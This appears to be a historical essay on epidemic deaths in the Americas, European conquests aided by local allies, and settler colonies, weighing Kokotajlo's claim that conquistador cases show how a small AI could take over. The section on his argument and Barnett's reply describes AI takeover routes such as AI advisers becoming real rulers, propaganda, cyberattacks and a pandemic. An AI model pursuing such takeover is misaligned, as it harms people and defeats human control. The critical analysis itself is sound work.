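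Historians disagree about how many people this first epidemic killed. Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that it was a mild outbreak like those in Europe, and that later writers copied an exaggerated account by Franciscan friars. McCaa checked Brooks's sources, along with many Spanish and Nahuatl texts that Brooks hadn't used, and concluded that smallpox was several times deadlier in Mexico than in Europe. He declined to choose between death tolls of a fifth, a quarter and a third of the population, but considered half too high. Koch and colleagues cite him for a range of 30 to 50 percent, which is higher than his text supports.

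Two later epidemics probably killed more people. Mexicans called both *cocoliztli*, a Nahuatl word for a great sickness. A 1948 estimate, which Koch and colleagues repeat, is that the epidemic of 1545–1548 killed 80 percent of the population. The second began in 1576 and may have killed half of those who remained. Nobody is sure what the disease was. In 2018 geneticists found DNA from a kind of *Salmonella* that causes enteric fever in the teeth of people buried during the first outbreak. But Rodolfo Acuña-Soto and colleagues had argued in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (2002) that *cocoliztli* was a native disease that drought made worse. If they are right, the deadliest epidemic in Mexican history may not have been a virgin-soil epidemic.

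If central Mexico had 20 million people in 1519, smallpox killed 30 percent of them, and the epidemic of 1545 killed 80 percent of the rest, then 2.8 million would have remained, close to the 2.7 million that historians derive from a census of 1568. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation assumes that births exactly balanced all other deaths for half a century. But if these figures are even roughly right, about two-thirds of the epidemic deaths came after the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Disease helped the Spaniards win the war, but it probably did more to prevent the Mexicans from driving them out later.

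### How many people there were in 1492

All estimates of the population decline start from an initial population that nobody counted. Central Mexico had no comprehensive census until 1568, almost fifty years after the Spaniards arrived. For earlier dates, researchers use baptism records, records of the tribute that towns paid, the remains of houses and the reported sizes of armies. Soldiers and friars had reasons to exaggerate, and tribute lists record goods rather than people.

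Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook estimated from tribute records that 25.3 million people lived in central Mexico in 1519. A later check of their method gave a range of 2.2 to 28 million. To estimate a population from tribute records, a historian must assume how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and what share of the population was exempt. If each true value could be anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half times the historian's guess, an estimate of 10 million is compatible with anything from 3 million to 34 million.

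The table compares the lowest and highest starting populations in Koch and colleagues' survey with a later count or estimate for the same region, and shows the decline each would imply.

| Region | Population before contact | Later population | Implied decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola | 60,000 to 8 million | 60,000 (1508) | 0 to 99% |
| Central Mexico | 2.2 to 52 million | 2.7 million (1568) | 0 to 95% |
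| Central America | 0.8 to 13.5 million | 540,000 (1650) | 33 to 96% |
| Peru and Bolivia | 3.3 to 14.2 million | 670,000 (1620) | 80 to 95% |
| United States and Canada | 0.9 to 18 million | 490,000 (1930s) | 46 to 97% |

Most of the lowest estimates of the population of the Americas before European contact come from researchers who distrusted the early reports and assumed that the population fell little before the first census. In 1939 Alfred Kroeber used roughly this reasoning to estimate 8.4 million people for the whole hemisphere. The assumption is hard to defend because eyewitnesses described mass death in the decades before the censuses.

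The highest estimates of the Americas' population before contact come from assuming a death rate and working backward. In 1966 the anthropologist Henry Dobyns took the lowest population reached after contact, about 4.5 million, and multiplied it by 20 and by 25, the ratios he thought typical of well-documented epidemics. This gave him 90 to 112.5 million people before contact. His total can't serve as evidence that 95 percent of them died, because multiplying by 20 already assumes that death rate.

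Koch and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute by combining 119 published estimates for seven regions, without judging their quality. They added up the regional estimates in every possible combination. The median total population for 1492 was 60.5 million, and the middle half of the results lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The median of five estimates for 1600 was 6 million, which implies that the population fell by 90 percent (87 to 92 percent across the middle half of the results).

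The range of 87 to 92 percent looks more precise than it is. It assumes a population of 6 million in 1600, but published estimates for the seventeenth century go up to 14.4 million, which would reduce the loss to 76 percent. The method also gives careful regional studies and rough guesses equal weight, so the range reflects the spread of scholarly opinion rather than the uncertainty in the evidence. If Maddison's estimate of 20 million for 1500 is right, a fall to 6 million is a loss of 70 percent.

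Soils and ice provide a partial check on estimates of the population loss. When farmers die, forest grows back over their fields, fires become rarer and the new trees take carbon dioxide out of the air. Antarctic ice cores show that carbon dioxide fell by 7 to 10 parts per million in the late 1500s and early 1600s, and Koch and colleagues attribute at least about half of this drop to regrowth, mostly in the Americas. But only half of the 24 charcoal records they examined show less burning in the 1500s, and they could link only half of those to a loss of people. Some climate researchers think wetter weather explains the decline in fires. The physical evidence fits a very large loss of population better than a small one, but it can't show whether the loss was closer to 70 or 90 percent.

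### Germs alone, or germs and conquest

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond wrote that the main killers in the Americas were Old World germs against which the inhabitants had "neither immune nor genetic resistance". Anyone who survives smallpox in childhood becomes immune to it, and the Icelandic case shows that Europeans without this immunity were also vulnerable. Genetic resistance would mean that Europeans inherited a protection that Native Americans lacked, so European children would have been more likely to survive than Native American children in the same conditions.

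Jones finds little support for a genetic difference in susceptibility to smallpox and measles. Both diseases probably reached Europe only in the second or third century, which left natural selection little time to change the European population much by 1500. When measles struck the isolated Yanomami of the Amazon in 1968, many died, but the geneticist James Neel found no sign of an inborn weakness. Later tests on the Yanomami and other Amazonian groups showed normal immune responses to measles and to several vaccines. Diamond had cited a study from India in which children with type A blood were seven times as likely to catch smallpox. But nearly all Native Americans have type O, so on that evidence they should have been safer than Europeans.

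The Yanomami responded unusually to tuberculosis, though perhaps because many already carried parasites. The immunologist Francis Black suggested that Native Americans had such similar immune systems that a virus adapted to one person was already adapted to the next, which Jones considers plausible but speculative. Inherited susceptibility nevertheless remains the most widely accepted explanation, according to *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*.

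The larger dispute is over how much colonisers' actions contributed to the deaths. *Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund 2015), a collection by archaeologists, anthropologists and historians, argues that scholars have overstated the role of disease. It accepts that disease did terrible harm, but argues that war, slavery, forced removal and the loss of land helped to cause epidemics, made them deadlier and held back recovery. People driven off their fields were hungry when the next infection came. Missions and mining camps crowded people together, and slave raids sent the sick fleeing to their neighbours. Jones reaches a similar conclusion and also objects on moral grounds that treating the deaths as an automatic result of contact implies nobody was to blame.

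The two sides are closer than they appear. Crosby's 1976 article gave considerable weight to hunger and social chaos, and Jones accepts that infectious disease had the dominant role. They mainly disagree about how many people would have died if the same germs had arrived with traders who then went home.

In 1614 the English captain John Smith found the New England coast "well inhabited". In 1619 another visitor described villages there that had recently been populous and were now empty. The first lasting English settlement in the region was not founded until 1620. Jones warns that some villagers may have moved away, but accounts of an epidemic in those years leave little doubt that many died before any colonist took their land.

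Evidence from New Mexico supports the critics. Koch and colleagues cite a 2016 archaeological study by Matthew Liebmann and colleagues of the Jemez people, whose numbers fell by 87 percent. Liebmann's team found that the collapse began only after Franciscan priests set up missions in the 1620s, although there had been occasional contact since Spaniards first passed through about eighty years earlier. The two cases suggest that germs alone could empty a region but did not reliably do so, and that living under colonial rule made a severe loss much more likely.

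### Crash and recovery in Brazil

Censuses from modern Brazil show what happens after contact in far more detail than any colonial record. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) covers 238 indigenous societies that have survived contact with outsiders, many of them first contacted in the twentieth century or later. It dates contact from the start of lasting peaceful relations, so much of the violence and some of the epidemics came before that date.

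Twenty-two groups had population estimates from before contact, on average 45 years earlier. They had been 5.5 times as large then as they were at contact, so they had already lost about 82 percent of their people. After contact, a partly different set of 24 groups declined by an average of 43 percent. If a typical group went through both declines, it lost about 90 percent of its people, the same share that Koch and colleagues calculate for the hemisphere.

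The populations reached their lowest point an average of 8.6 years after contact, and most were growing by the end of the first decade. They then typically grew by about 4 percent a year, one of the fastest rates demographers have recorded, although some of the increase came from other groups joining them. At that rate, a population that has fallen by 80 percent regains its old size in about 41 years.

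Central Mexico did not recover like this. Its population reached a low of about 1.5 million in 1650, 130 years after the first smallpox epidemic. Later epidemics explain part of the difference. But *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) found across 117 epidemics that death rates fell steeply with time since peaceful contact. If sixteenth-century epidemics followed the same pattern, we would expect growth to have resumed well before 1650. The delay is some of the best evidence that forced labour and the loss of land slowed Mexico's recovery. The comparison isn't perfect, since modern Brazilians have had vaccines and antibiotics. Hamilton and colleagues found no sign that groups contacted later, or living nearer to towns, grew faster, but they caution that the effect of medicine is hard to detect in their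 data.

The groups in the census are also the ones that survived. About 75 percent of the societies known in Brazil when Europeans arrived no longer exist, so the average society did much worse than those in the census. Size seems to have made a large difference. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations, a group with two members at contact had a 98 percent chance of dying out within a century, while a group of more than 500 had almost no chance of doing so. A people of 10,000 can therefore recover from a 90 percent loss that may wipe out a people of 200. This is one reason why most of the societies destroyed were small, while the large populations of Mexico and Peru survived under colonial rule.

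### Diseases that killed Europeans

In tropical Africa, disease favoured the technologically weaker side. Malaria and yellow fever were common there, and Europeans had no more resistance to them than Mexicans had to smallpox. By 1783 British traders had been on the Guinea coast for two centuries, but Philip Curtin's *The White Man's Grave* (1961) shows that any British plan for West Africa still had to consider first how many Europeans would die. The historian K. G. Davies estimated that a European newcomer had a three-in-five chance of dying within a year.

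Curtin's best figures come from army records. Between 1819 and 1836, fevers killed 410 of every 1,000 white soldiers in Sierra Leone each year, but only 2.5 of every 1,000 African soldiers. At that rate, just over a third of a white garrison would survive two years. There were few white troops in some of these years, and many of the deaths in 1825 and 1826 occurred in the Gambia. Alexander Tulloch, the officer who compiled the statistics, thought the death rate in Sierra Leone itself was probably no more than 350 per 1,000. Even at that rate, an army could not stay there for long without constant replacements.

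Most of the African soldiers had caught these diseases as children and survived. Some also had inherited protection, such as the sickle-cell trait, which makes severe malaria less likely. This protection probably evolved because malaria had been killing Africans for thousands of years. Nobody has shown that genes mattered in the same way for smallpox.

The same diseases protected some people outside Africa. Between 1791 and 1803, France sent 59,000 soldiers to crush the slave revolt in its Caribbean colony of Saint-Domingue, and more than three-quarters of them died of yellow fever, according to the blog review *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*. The former slaves won and founded Haiti.

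Disease helped keep Europeans on the African coast by making conquest much harder. Many African states were also strong enough to defeat a small expedition, and traders could buy gold and slaves without ruling anyone. In 1820 two French chemists isolated quinine, a drug against malaria, from the bark of the cinchona tree. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger River lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 the crew of a second expedition took quinine every day, and none of them died.

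Quinine only partly explains the sudden conquest of Africa after 1880, because steamboats and breech-loading rifles arrived in the same decades. The drug also did nothing against yellow fever, and armies often used it badly. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, about 25 of its soldiers died in combat and more than 5,000 died of disease, mainly malaria. France annexed the island the next year.

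## Conquest by small forces with better weapons and local allies

Europeans did not always need disease to conquer. Disease hindered the French in Madagascar, and the Portuguese brought no new epidemic when they took ports in India and Malaya. Weapons, organisation and local politics must therefore explain much of the record of European conquest. These causes are hard to separate because the Europeans were usually few and often fought alongside soldiers who came mostly from the region being invaded.

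### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, 13 horses, a few cannons and 200 islanders from Cuba. The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan, that collected tribute from many smaller states. The coastal Totonacs resented the Aztec tax collectors and told Cortés about Tlaxcala, an independent inland state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo says in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* that local people were coaching Cortés "all the time".

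The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they allied with him. In September 1519 his horsemen and steel swords held off much larger forces, but he was losing men he couldn't replace and would probably have lost a longer war. Tlaxcala's leaders then decided to use the Spaniards against their old enemy, the Aztecs, which arguably mattered more than any decision Cortés made. He went on to Cholula with several thousand Tlaxcalans, and together they killed about 3,000 people there, by Cortés's count. He entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November.

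In the usual account, which a University of Idaho chronology follows, Cortés arrested the emperor Moctezuma six days later and then ruled through him. But the historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma stayed in control for months, and that Cortés invented the early arrest to convince his king that the emperor had submitted.

In the spring of 1520 Cortés marched back to the coast, beat a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the people of Tenochtitlan revolted. Moctezuma died at the end of June. The Spaniards fled at night, losing several hundred men. Tlaxcala's leaders debated whether to kill those who reached them, and decided to keep the alliance.

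The siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521. By then Texcoco, the empire's second city, had changed sides, and many smaller subjects had followed. Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers, most of whom had been Aztec subjects. According to Kirkus Reviews, he estimates that there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard and that the combined force was four to five times the size of the enemy's. These figures are rough because nobody kept a muster roll of the native troops. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000 allies and about 1,000 Spaniards, which still makes the army about 99 percent indigenous.

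The allies could also stop the war by leaving. In one battle at the end of June, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the company. They executed the captives on top of the main temple, and tens of thousands of allied soldiers then went home. The allies returned in July, when hunger and smallpox had worn down the defenders, and the last emperor surrendered on 13 August.

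Restall writes in his Oxford University Press essay that Texcoco and Tlaxcala, rather than the thousand Spaniards, were best placed to take over the region that August. Spanish captains and their native allies kept campaigning in and around the old empire for another 26 years, while the Spaniards gradually turned those allies into subjects. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges, but most of the other allies ended up paying tribute to Spaniards instead of Aztecs.

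### Peru, 1532–1572

Francisco Pizarro knew what Cortés had done and planned to copy it. According to *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), a retelling of Kim MacQuarrie's history, he landed in northern Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers (62 on horseback), about a dozen primitive guns and four cannons. The Inca Empire had perhaps 10 million people, but Lakeman puts the number of ethnic Incas, who ruled it, at only 100,000. They had conquered most of its territory in the previous 60 years or so, and many of their subjects belonged to peoples who had been independent within living memory.

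The empire had also just come out of a civil war. The emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir had both died, probably of smallpox, and two of the emperor's other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, had fought over the throne for four years. Atahualpa won at about the time Pizarro arrived. He let the Spaniards come inland to the town of Cajamarca, near his army's camp, and on 16 November he went to meet them in the main square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men were hiding in the buildings around the square. They opened fire, charged on horseback, seized Atahualpa and killed perhaps 2,000 people without losing a man.

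No Andean allies fought for Pizarro that day, so Cajamarca is the best evidence in these cases for what horses and steel could do by themselves. It is weaker evidence about a pitched battle, because Atahualpa's army never fought one. Its commanders held back while he was a captive. The Spaniards executed him in July 1533, even though he had paid an enormous ransom in gold.

Pizarro presented himself to Huascar's defeated party as its avenger and gained allies on the march to Cuzco, the capital. He took the city in late 1533 and installed Manco, a half-brother of the two rivals, as a puppet emperor. Manco soon found he had no real power. In 1536 he raised an army of tens of thousands and besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cuzco, while his generals wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

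In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall judges that Manco would probably have destroyed the garrison if it had had no Andean allies. It had fewer than 1,000 at the start, but the number passed 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides. Manco's people were also learning from the Spanish. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, cites examples from Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Manco eventually withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains, where he and his sons kept a small Inca state going until 1572, long after rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541.

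### Ports in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque led the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean from 1509 to 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had steel, horses and gunpowder, and some had more cannons than he did. His main advantage was at sea, where Portuguese ships could carry heavy guns and fire them in broadsides.

Albuquerque also benefited from local rivalries. Timoji, a Hindu sea captain with his own quarrels, urged him to attack Goa and supplied men and information. Albuquerque took the city in early 1510, lost it within months when its Muslim ruler returned with an army, and retook it in November. In 1511 he captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, with roughly 900 Portuguese and a few hundred Indian soldiers. Chinese merchants in the harbour, who resented the sultan, lent him boats.

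Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that Albuquerque completed his plan to seize the Indian Ocean's strategic ports by 1513. Albuquerque and another commander attacked Calicut in 1510 and were driven off. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, so spices kept reaching Egypt by the old route. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. In 1521 and 1522 Ming fleets defeated Portuguese ships off southern China. The Portuguese had won a string of harbours but mostly left the large inland states alone.

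### Bengal, 1757–1765

In Bengal, the English East India Company went from holding a harbour to ruling the surrounding country. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta from the company, and Robert Clive sailed from Madras and retook it. Clive then joined a plot by Bengal's leading bankers and Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's generals, to replace the nawab.

At Plassey, in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, about 2,100 of them Indian. The nawab had around 50,000, but Mir Jafar and his fellow plotters kept most of them out of the fighting. Fewer than 30 of Clive's men died. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers huge sums, including £234,000 to Clive himself.

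Plassey was closer to a coup than a conquest. The military test came at Buxar in 1764, after Mir Jafar's successor fell out with the Company and allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. The Company's 7,000 soldiers, nearly nine-tenths of them Indian, beat an army of perhaps 40,000. Both sides had muskets and artillery, but the Company's troops had better drill and faster-firing field guns, and could generally expect to be paid. Even so, about 12 percent of the Company's soldiers were killed or wounded.

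In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company could then use this revenue to hire Indian soldiers, which made each later conquest easier to pay for. It had needed a technological edge to win at Buxar, but once it had Bengal's revenue, a modest edge was enough.

### Omdurman and the partition of Africa

The gap in weapons was far wider by the time Europeans divided Africa. In 1897 the Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm, sent about 500 African soldiers and 30 Europeans against the emirate of Nupe, in what is now Nigeria. With machine guns and artillery, they defeated an army that contemporaries estimated at about 30,000.

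The Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, is a well-known example. An Islamic state founded by a religious leader known as the Mahdi had ruled there since 1885. On 2 September 1898, about 52,000 of its soldiers attacked an Anglo-Egyptian army of roughly 25,800 under Herbert Kitchener. Many had only spears and swords, and they advanced across open ground towards magazine rifles, machine guns, field artillery and gunboats on the Nile. About 11,000 of the attackers died. Kitchener's army lost 48 dead and 382 wounded, and nearly half of its dead fell in a single cavalry charge that achieved little.

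Casualties on the winning side give a crude measure of the technological gap. The Company lost 12 percent of its force at Buxar, counting wounded, and Kitchener lost less than 2 percent. An industrial army could still lose a battle, as the British did in January 1879, when about 20,000 Zulus overran their camp at Isandlwana and killed more than 1,300 of its roughly 1,800 defenders. But the British sent reinforcements and defeated the Zulu kingdom within six months.

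Local soldiers were still essential at this stage. Two-thirds of Kitchener's army was Egyptian or Sudanese, and some of the Sudanese had earlier fought on the Mahdi's side. The table compares the forces in these battles. Most of the numbers are approximate, and those for the losing side come largely from the winners, who had reason to exaggerate.

| Battle | Europeans | Non-European troops on their side | Non-European share | Opponents |
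|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | 900 | 200 or more | About 20% | Perhaps 20,000 |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | About 99% | 40,000–300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | None in the fighting | 0% | Several thousand, mostly unarmed |
| Cuzco, 1536 | 190 | 1,000–4,000 | 84–95% | Tens of thousands |
| Plassey, 1757 | 900 | 2,100 | 70% | 50,000, most of whom did not fight |
| Buxar, 1764 | 860 | 6,200 | 88% | 40,000 |
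| Omdurman, 1898 | 8,200 | 17,600 | 68% | 52,000 |

### How much the weapons explain

Many historians have attributed these victories to a "military revolution" in which constant war between European states produced gunpowder armies, drilled infantry and governments that could pay for them, giving Europeans an advantage overseas. The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects this account for the centuries before industrialisation. In *Myths of military revolution* he points out that European expeditions to other continents lacked the revolution's defining features. Cortés and Pizarro led bands of adventurers, many of whom had bought their weapons on credit. Many colonies began as private ventures with shareholders, according to the Times Higher Education review of Sharman's 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*.

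Sharman thinks Europeans expanded before 1800 by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to rulers they could not beat. They asked the Mughal and Chinese empires for permission to trade and stayed only as long as those empires tolerated them. He attributes much of their success in the Americas to disease. According to London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, they won "by default" at sea because most Asian and African states cared little about naval war.

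His account fits the dates well. Western Europeans had colonised very few countries outside the Americas by 1750, which is hard to explain if they had a general military lead. It fits two of the battles in the table less well. At Buxar the Company won with European drill and artillery, before industrialisation and against a much larger army that also had guns. At Cajamarca the Spaniards fought without allies or revolutionary tactics, but they had horses and steel, which were old technologies in Europe and unknown in Peru. His evidence that Europeans lacked one kind of advantage therefore doesn't rule out others.

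The allies' share of the troops is also a poor measure of how much they contributed to the victory. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without breaking their empire. After joining with a few hundred Spaniards, it helped destroy the Aztec capital in two years. The Spaniards made up only 1 percent of the army, but their cannons, cavalry and 13 armed ships on the lake around the city may have decided the war. Smallpox and the defection of Texcoco also contributed.

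Ronald Robinson, a historian of the British Empire, extended the argument about allies from war to government in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He argued that Europeans could rarely afford to rule by force, so they relied on local collaborators such as princes, chiefs, merchants and tax collectors. Each collaborator had to keep bargains with both the Europeans and the people he governed. If the Europeans demanded too much, he lost his following and could no longer help them keep control. Robinson thought this dependence explained both how empires began and why they ended, since colonial rulers left when they ran out of willing collaborators.

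British India around 1900 supports his argument. About a thousand senior officials administered nearly 300 million people, and Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by two to one. His argument explains Omdurman less well. Kitchener needed Egyptian and Sudanese troops, but he could win without any faction betraying the Mahdist state. As the gap in weapons grew, Europeans depended less on division among their enemies to win battles, though they still needed collaborators to govern afterwards.

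### Peoples without a capital to capture

In the Americas, peoples with no central ruler were often harder to conquer, as we would expect if conquest depended on collaborators. Nobody could surrender on behalf of everyone. The historian Alistair Hennessy writes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. The Spaniards could take over an empire's tribute system by replacing the people at the top, but where no such system existed, they had to build one village by village.

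The Mapuche, who destroyed the Spanish towns in southern Chile after 1598, had no king or capital. Their lineages chose war leaders for particular campaigns, so capturing one did little to end the resistance. They also had decades to study the Spanish, and by the end of the sixteenth century they were breeding horses and using long pikes against Spanish cavalry. Spain had to maintain a paid army on the frontier, and in a 1641 treaty it recognised Mapuche land south of the Biobío River. The Itza Maya also kept an independent kingdom, in the forests of northern Guatemala, until 1697.

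Lacking a central government did not by itself protect a society from conquest. The Spaniards overran the small chiefdoms of the Caribbean in a generation. The Mapuche held out longer because they were also numerous and far from Spain's main bases, and after the early gold ran out, their land offered too little to justify the cost of a long war. Chile defeated them in the 1880s with railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles.

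### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo uses the conquests in Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean to argue that a small AI with a modest advantage could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. The conquerors he describes had few resources and only a slight lead in technology, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the conquerors' success. He thinks that if Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He infers that the Spaniards also had better diplomacy and strategy, which they owed to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades, while the peoples they attacked had never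 met anyone like them.

The experience probably mattered, especially at Cajamarca, where Atahualpa knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. But a real case similar to the thought experiment suggests a different answer. In the 1790s Kamehameha, the ruler of part of the island of Hawaii, acquired European guns, cannons and two British sailors as advisers, and by 1795 he had conquered most of the archipelago. Better weapons could be enough for a local ruler to win, at least against neighbours who had fewer of them.

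Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover might also work through people. He imagines a human faction with AI advisers defeating a faction without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers. With good enough software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, they would need no new physical technology. His talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror can start with a small force. On this account, the native armies at Tenochtitlan are an example of how takeover works rather than an objection to his argument.

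### The reply that disease did the work

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the future of AI, objected that Old World diseases had destroyed these societies and that Spanish weapons and cunning were secondary. He thought the better lesson was that an AI might use a pandemic. He also pointed out that the Portuguese, who had no help from disease, took only ports.

Kokotajlo replied that if a small force could defeat a society 10,000 times its size after disease had cut that society's strength by 90 percent, it could still defeat one 1,000 times its size without the help of disease. Barnett answered that a society loses more than 90 percent of its power when 90 percent of its people die, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo then added a caveat to the essay, limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew it, saying that three long history books had shown his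 original claims to be correct.

Barnett overstated the deaths during the conquest, since most of the epidemic deaths in central Mexico probably came after it. Estimates of epidemic deaths in Peru before Pizarro vary widely. Lakeman gives about 200,000, or 2 percent of the population, while Barnett cites figures of 60 to 90 percent that include deaths in later years.

But the order of events in Mexico supports Barnett more than Kokotajlo allows. Before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the city and been driven out by the Aztecs. He took it only after the epidemic, though the disease killed many of his allies as well as his enemies. After reading more, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox above 10 percent and possibly above 50 percent. If the true figure is near 10 percent, the caveat should have stayed. In Peru, smallpox probably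 set off the civil war that gave Pizarro his opening, although empires have had succession wars without epidemics. Bengal supports Kokotajlo better than Mexico or Peru, because the court Clive found there was divided without a new disease.

### The allies' war and the choice of cases

Other critics said that Kokotajlo had mistaken a war among local peoples for a Spanish conquest. Recent historians would mostly agree. Dyck considers the question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires misleading, and he traces its popularity to the conquistadors' own accounts and to William Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru, published in the 1840s. Kokotajlo asked that question and read Prescott, among others, to check his answer.

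The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is therefore misleading. It compares the Spaniards who landed with the whole population or army they eventually overcame, but they never fought at those odds. If Restall's estimate is right, the Aztecs were outnumbered in 1521, and the ratio shows only how small a founding member of a winning coalition can be.

A less damaging objection is that the Spanish took decades to establish control. Kokotajlo answered that a society has lost once it has no realistic chance of expelling the newcomers, even if their rule takes decades to impose. That is a sensible test, but by that standard Mexico probably hadn't yet lost in August 1521, because Texcoco and Tlaxcala together could have overwhelmed a thousand Spaniards. They lost that chance over the following decades, as ships brought more settlers and epidemics killed most of the people of Texcoco and Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo's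 claim that the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home" therefore holds only for their opening years, and even then Cortés relied on men and supplies from Spain's Caribbean colonies.

He also chose his cases because they succeeded. He predicted that he would find a third conqueror like Cortés and Pizarro, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence. But when someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, he could only guess that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. One of them landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of Mexico, led an expedition into the northern Inca Empire in 1534, lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes and found that a rival Spaniard had got there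 first. The Portuguese defeats at Calicut, at Aden and off China also belong on the list of failures.

These failures do not refute Kokotajlo's claim about what is possible. But in Mexico, Peru and Bengal, the society was already divided, and a powerful faction inside it expected to use the newcomers and remain in charge. None of his cases shows a small force defeating a large society that had united against it. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reasons to ally with the Spaniards in 1519, since they could see the Aztec armies around them and could not know how many more Spaniards would come.

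## Settlers taking land: Tasmania and mainland Australia

The Spaniards in Mexico and the East India Company in Bengal lived off the people they conquered. They needed peasants to pay tribute and taxes, and local nobles and officials to collect them. In a *settler colony*, the newcomers want the land and come to outnumber the inhabitants. Settlers don't need the inhabitants' taxes, and often don't need their labour, so they lose little if the inhabitants leave or die. Settler colonies were usually the deadliest for the people already there, although colonisers who wanted labour could also kill on a huge scale, as the Spaniards did on Hispaniola.

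### Land and labour

Tasmania had almost nothing for a conqueror to tax. Its people hunted kangaroos, gathered shellfish and moved with the seasons, so they had no harvests to hand over and no tribute system for a newcomer to run. Most estimates put the population in 1803 between 3,500 and 7,000 on about 65,000 square kilometres, or one person for every 9 to 19 square kilometres. By comparison, Maddison's estimate of 110 million people in India in 1500 works out at about 26 per square kilometre. But the island could feed very large numbers of sheep, and British mills would buy the wool. The settlers didn't need local shepherds, because the British government sent them convicts.

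The historian Patrick Wolfe built a general theory on this contrast between land and labour. According to an E-International Relations essay, he argued that other colonisers preserved the colonised society to exploit it, while settlers wanted the land and meant to stay. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) calls settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". By elimination he means anything that ends a native society's hold on the land, including killing, expulsion and assimilation. In The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?*, he described assimilation as getting rid of Native people by converting them into settlers.

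His theory fits the United States well. Slaveholders there owned Black people's labour and wanted more of it, and American law came to treat anyone with a known African ancestor as Black. But officials often stopped counting people as Native American once they had enough white ancestors, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

But many settlers depended on the people they dispossessed. In South Africa, white farmers and mine owners took most of the land but relied on African workers, and Africans remained a large majority. Cattle stations in northern Australia ran largely on Aboriginal labour. If elimination were inherent in settling, as Wolfe argues, these cases should look more like Tasmania. Wolfe could reply that the inhabitants still lost their land. But if both massacres and mission schools count as elimination, very few outcomes could contradict his theory.

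The economic part of Miller's argument is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the word "inherently". Settlers had less reason to keep the inhabitants alive where they wanted the land more and the labour less. Miller's Australian precedent therefore applies to AI only if AI would compete with people for resources and have little use for the people themselves.

### Sheep and war in Tasmania

Britain occupied Tasmania, which it called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803, partly to keep the French out. The first party had 49 colonists. Nobody counted the Aboriginal inhabitants. *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements, 2013), a doctoral thesis that catalogues every recorded violent incident, estimates that there were about 3,500. The historian Lyndall Ryan gives 7,000 in *List of multiple killings of Aborigines in Tasmania*. Keith Windschuttle, a writer who thinks most historians have exaggerated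 the violence, argued for fewer than 2,000.

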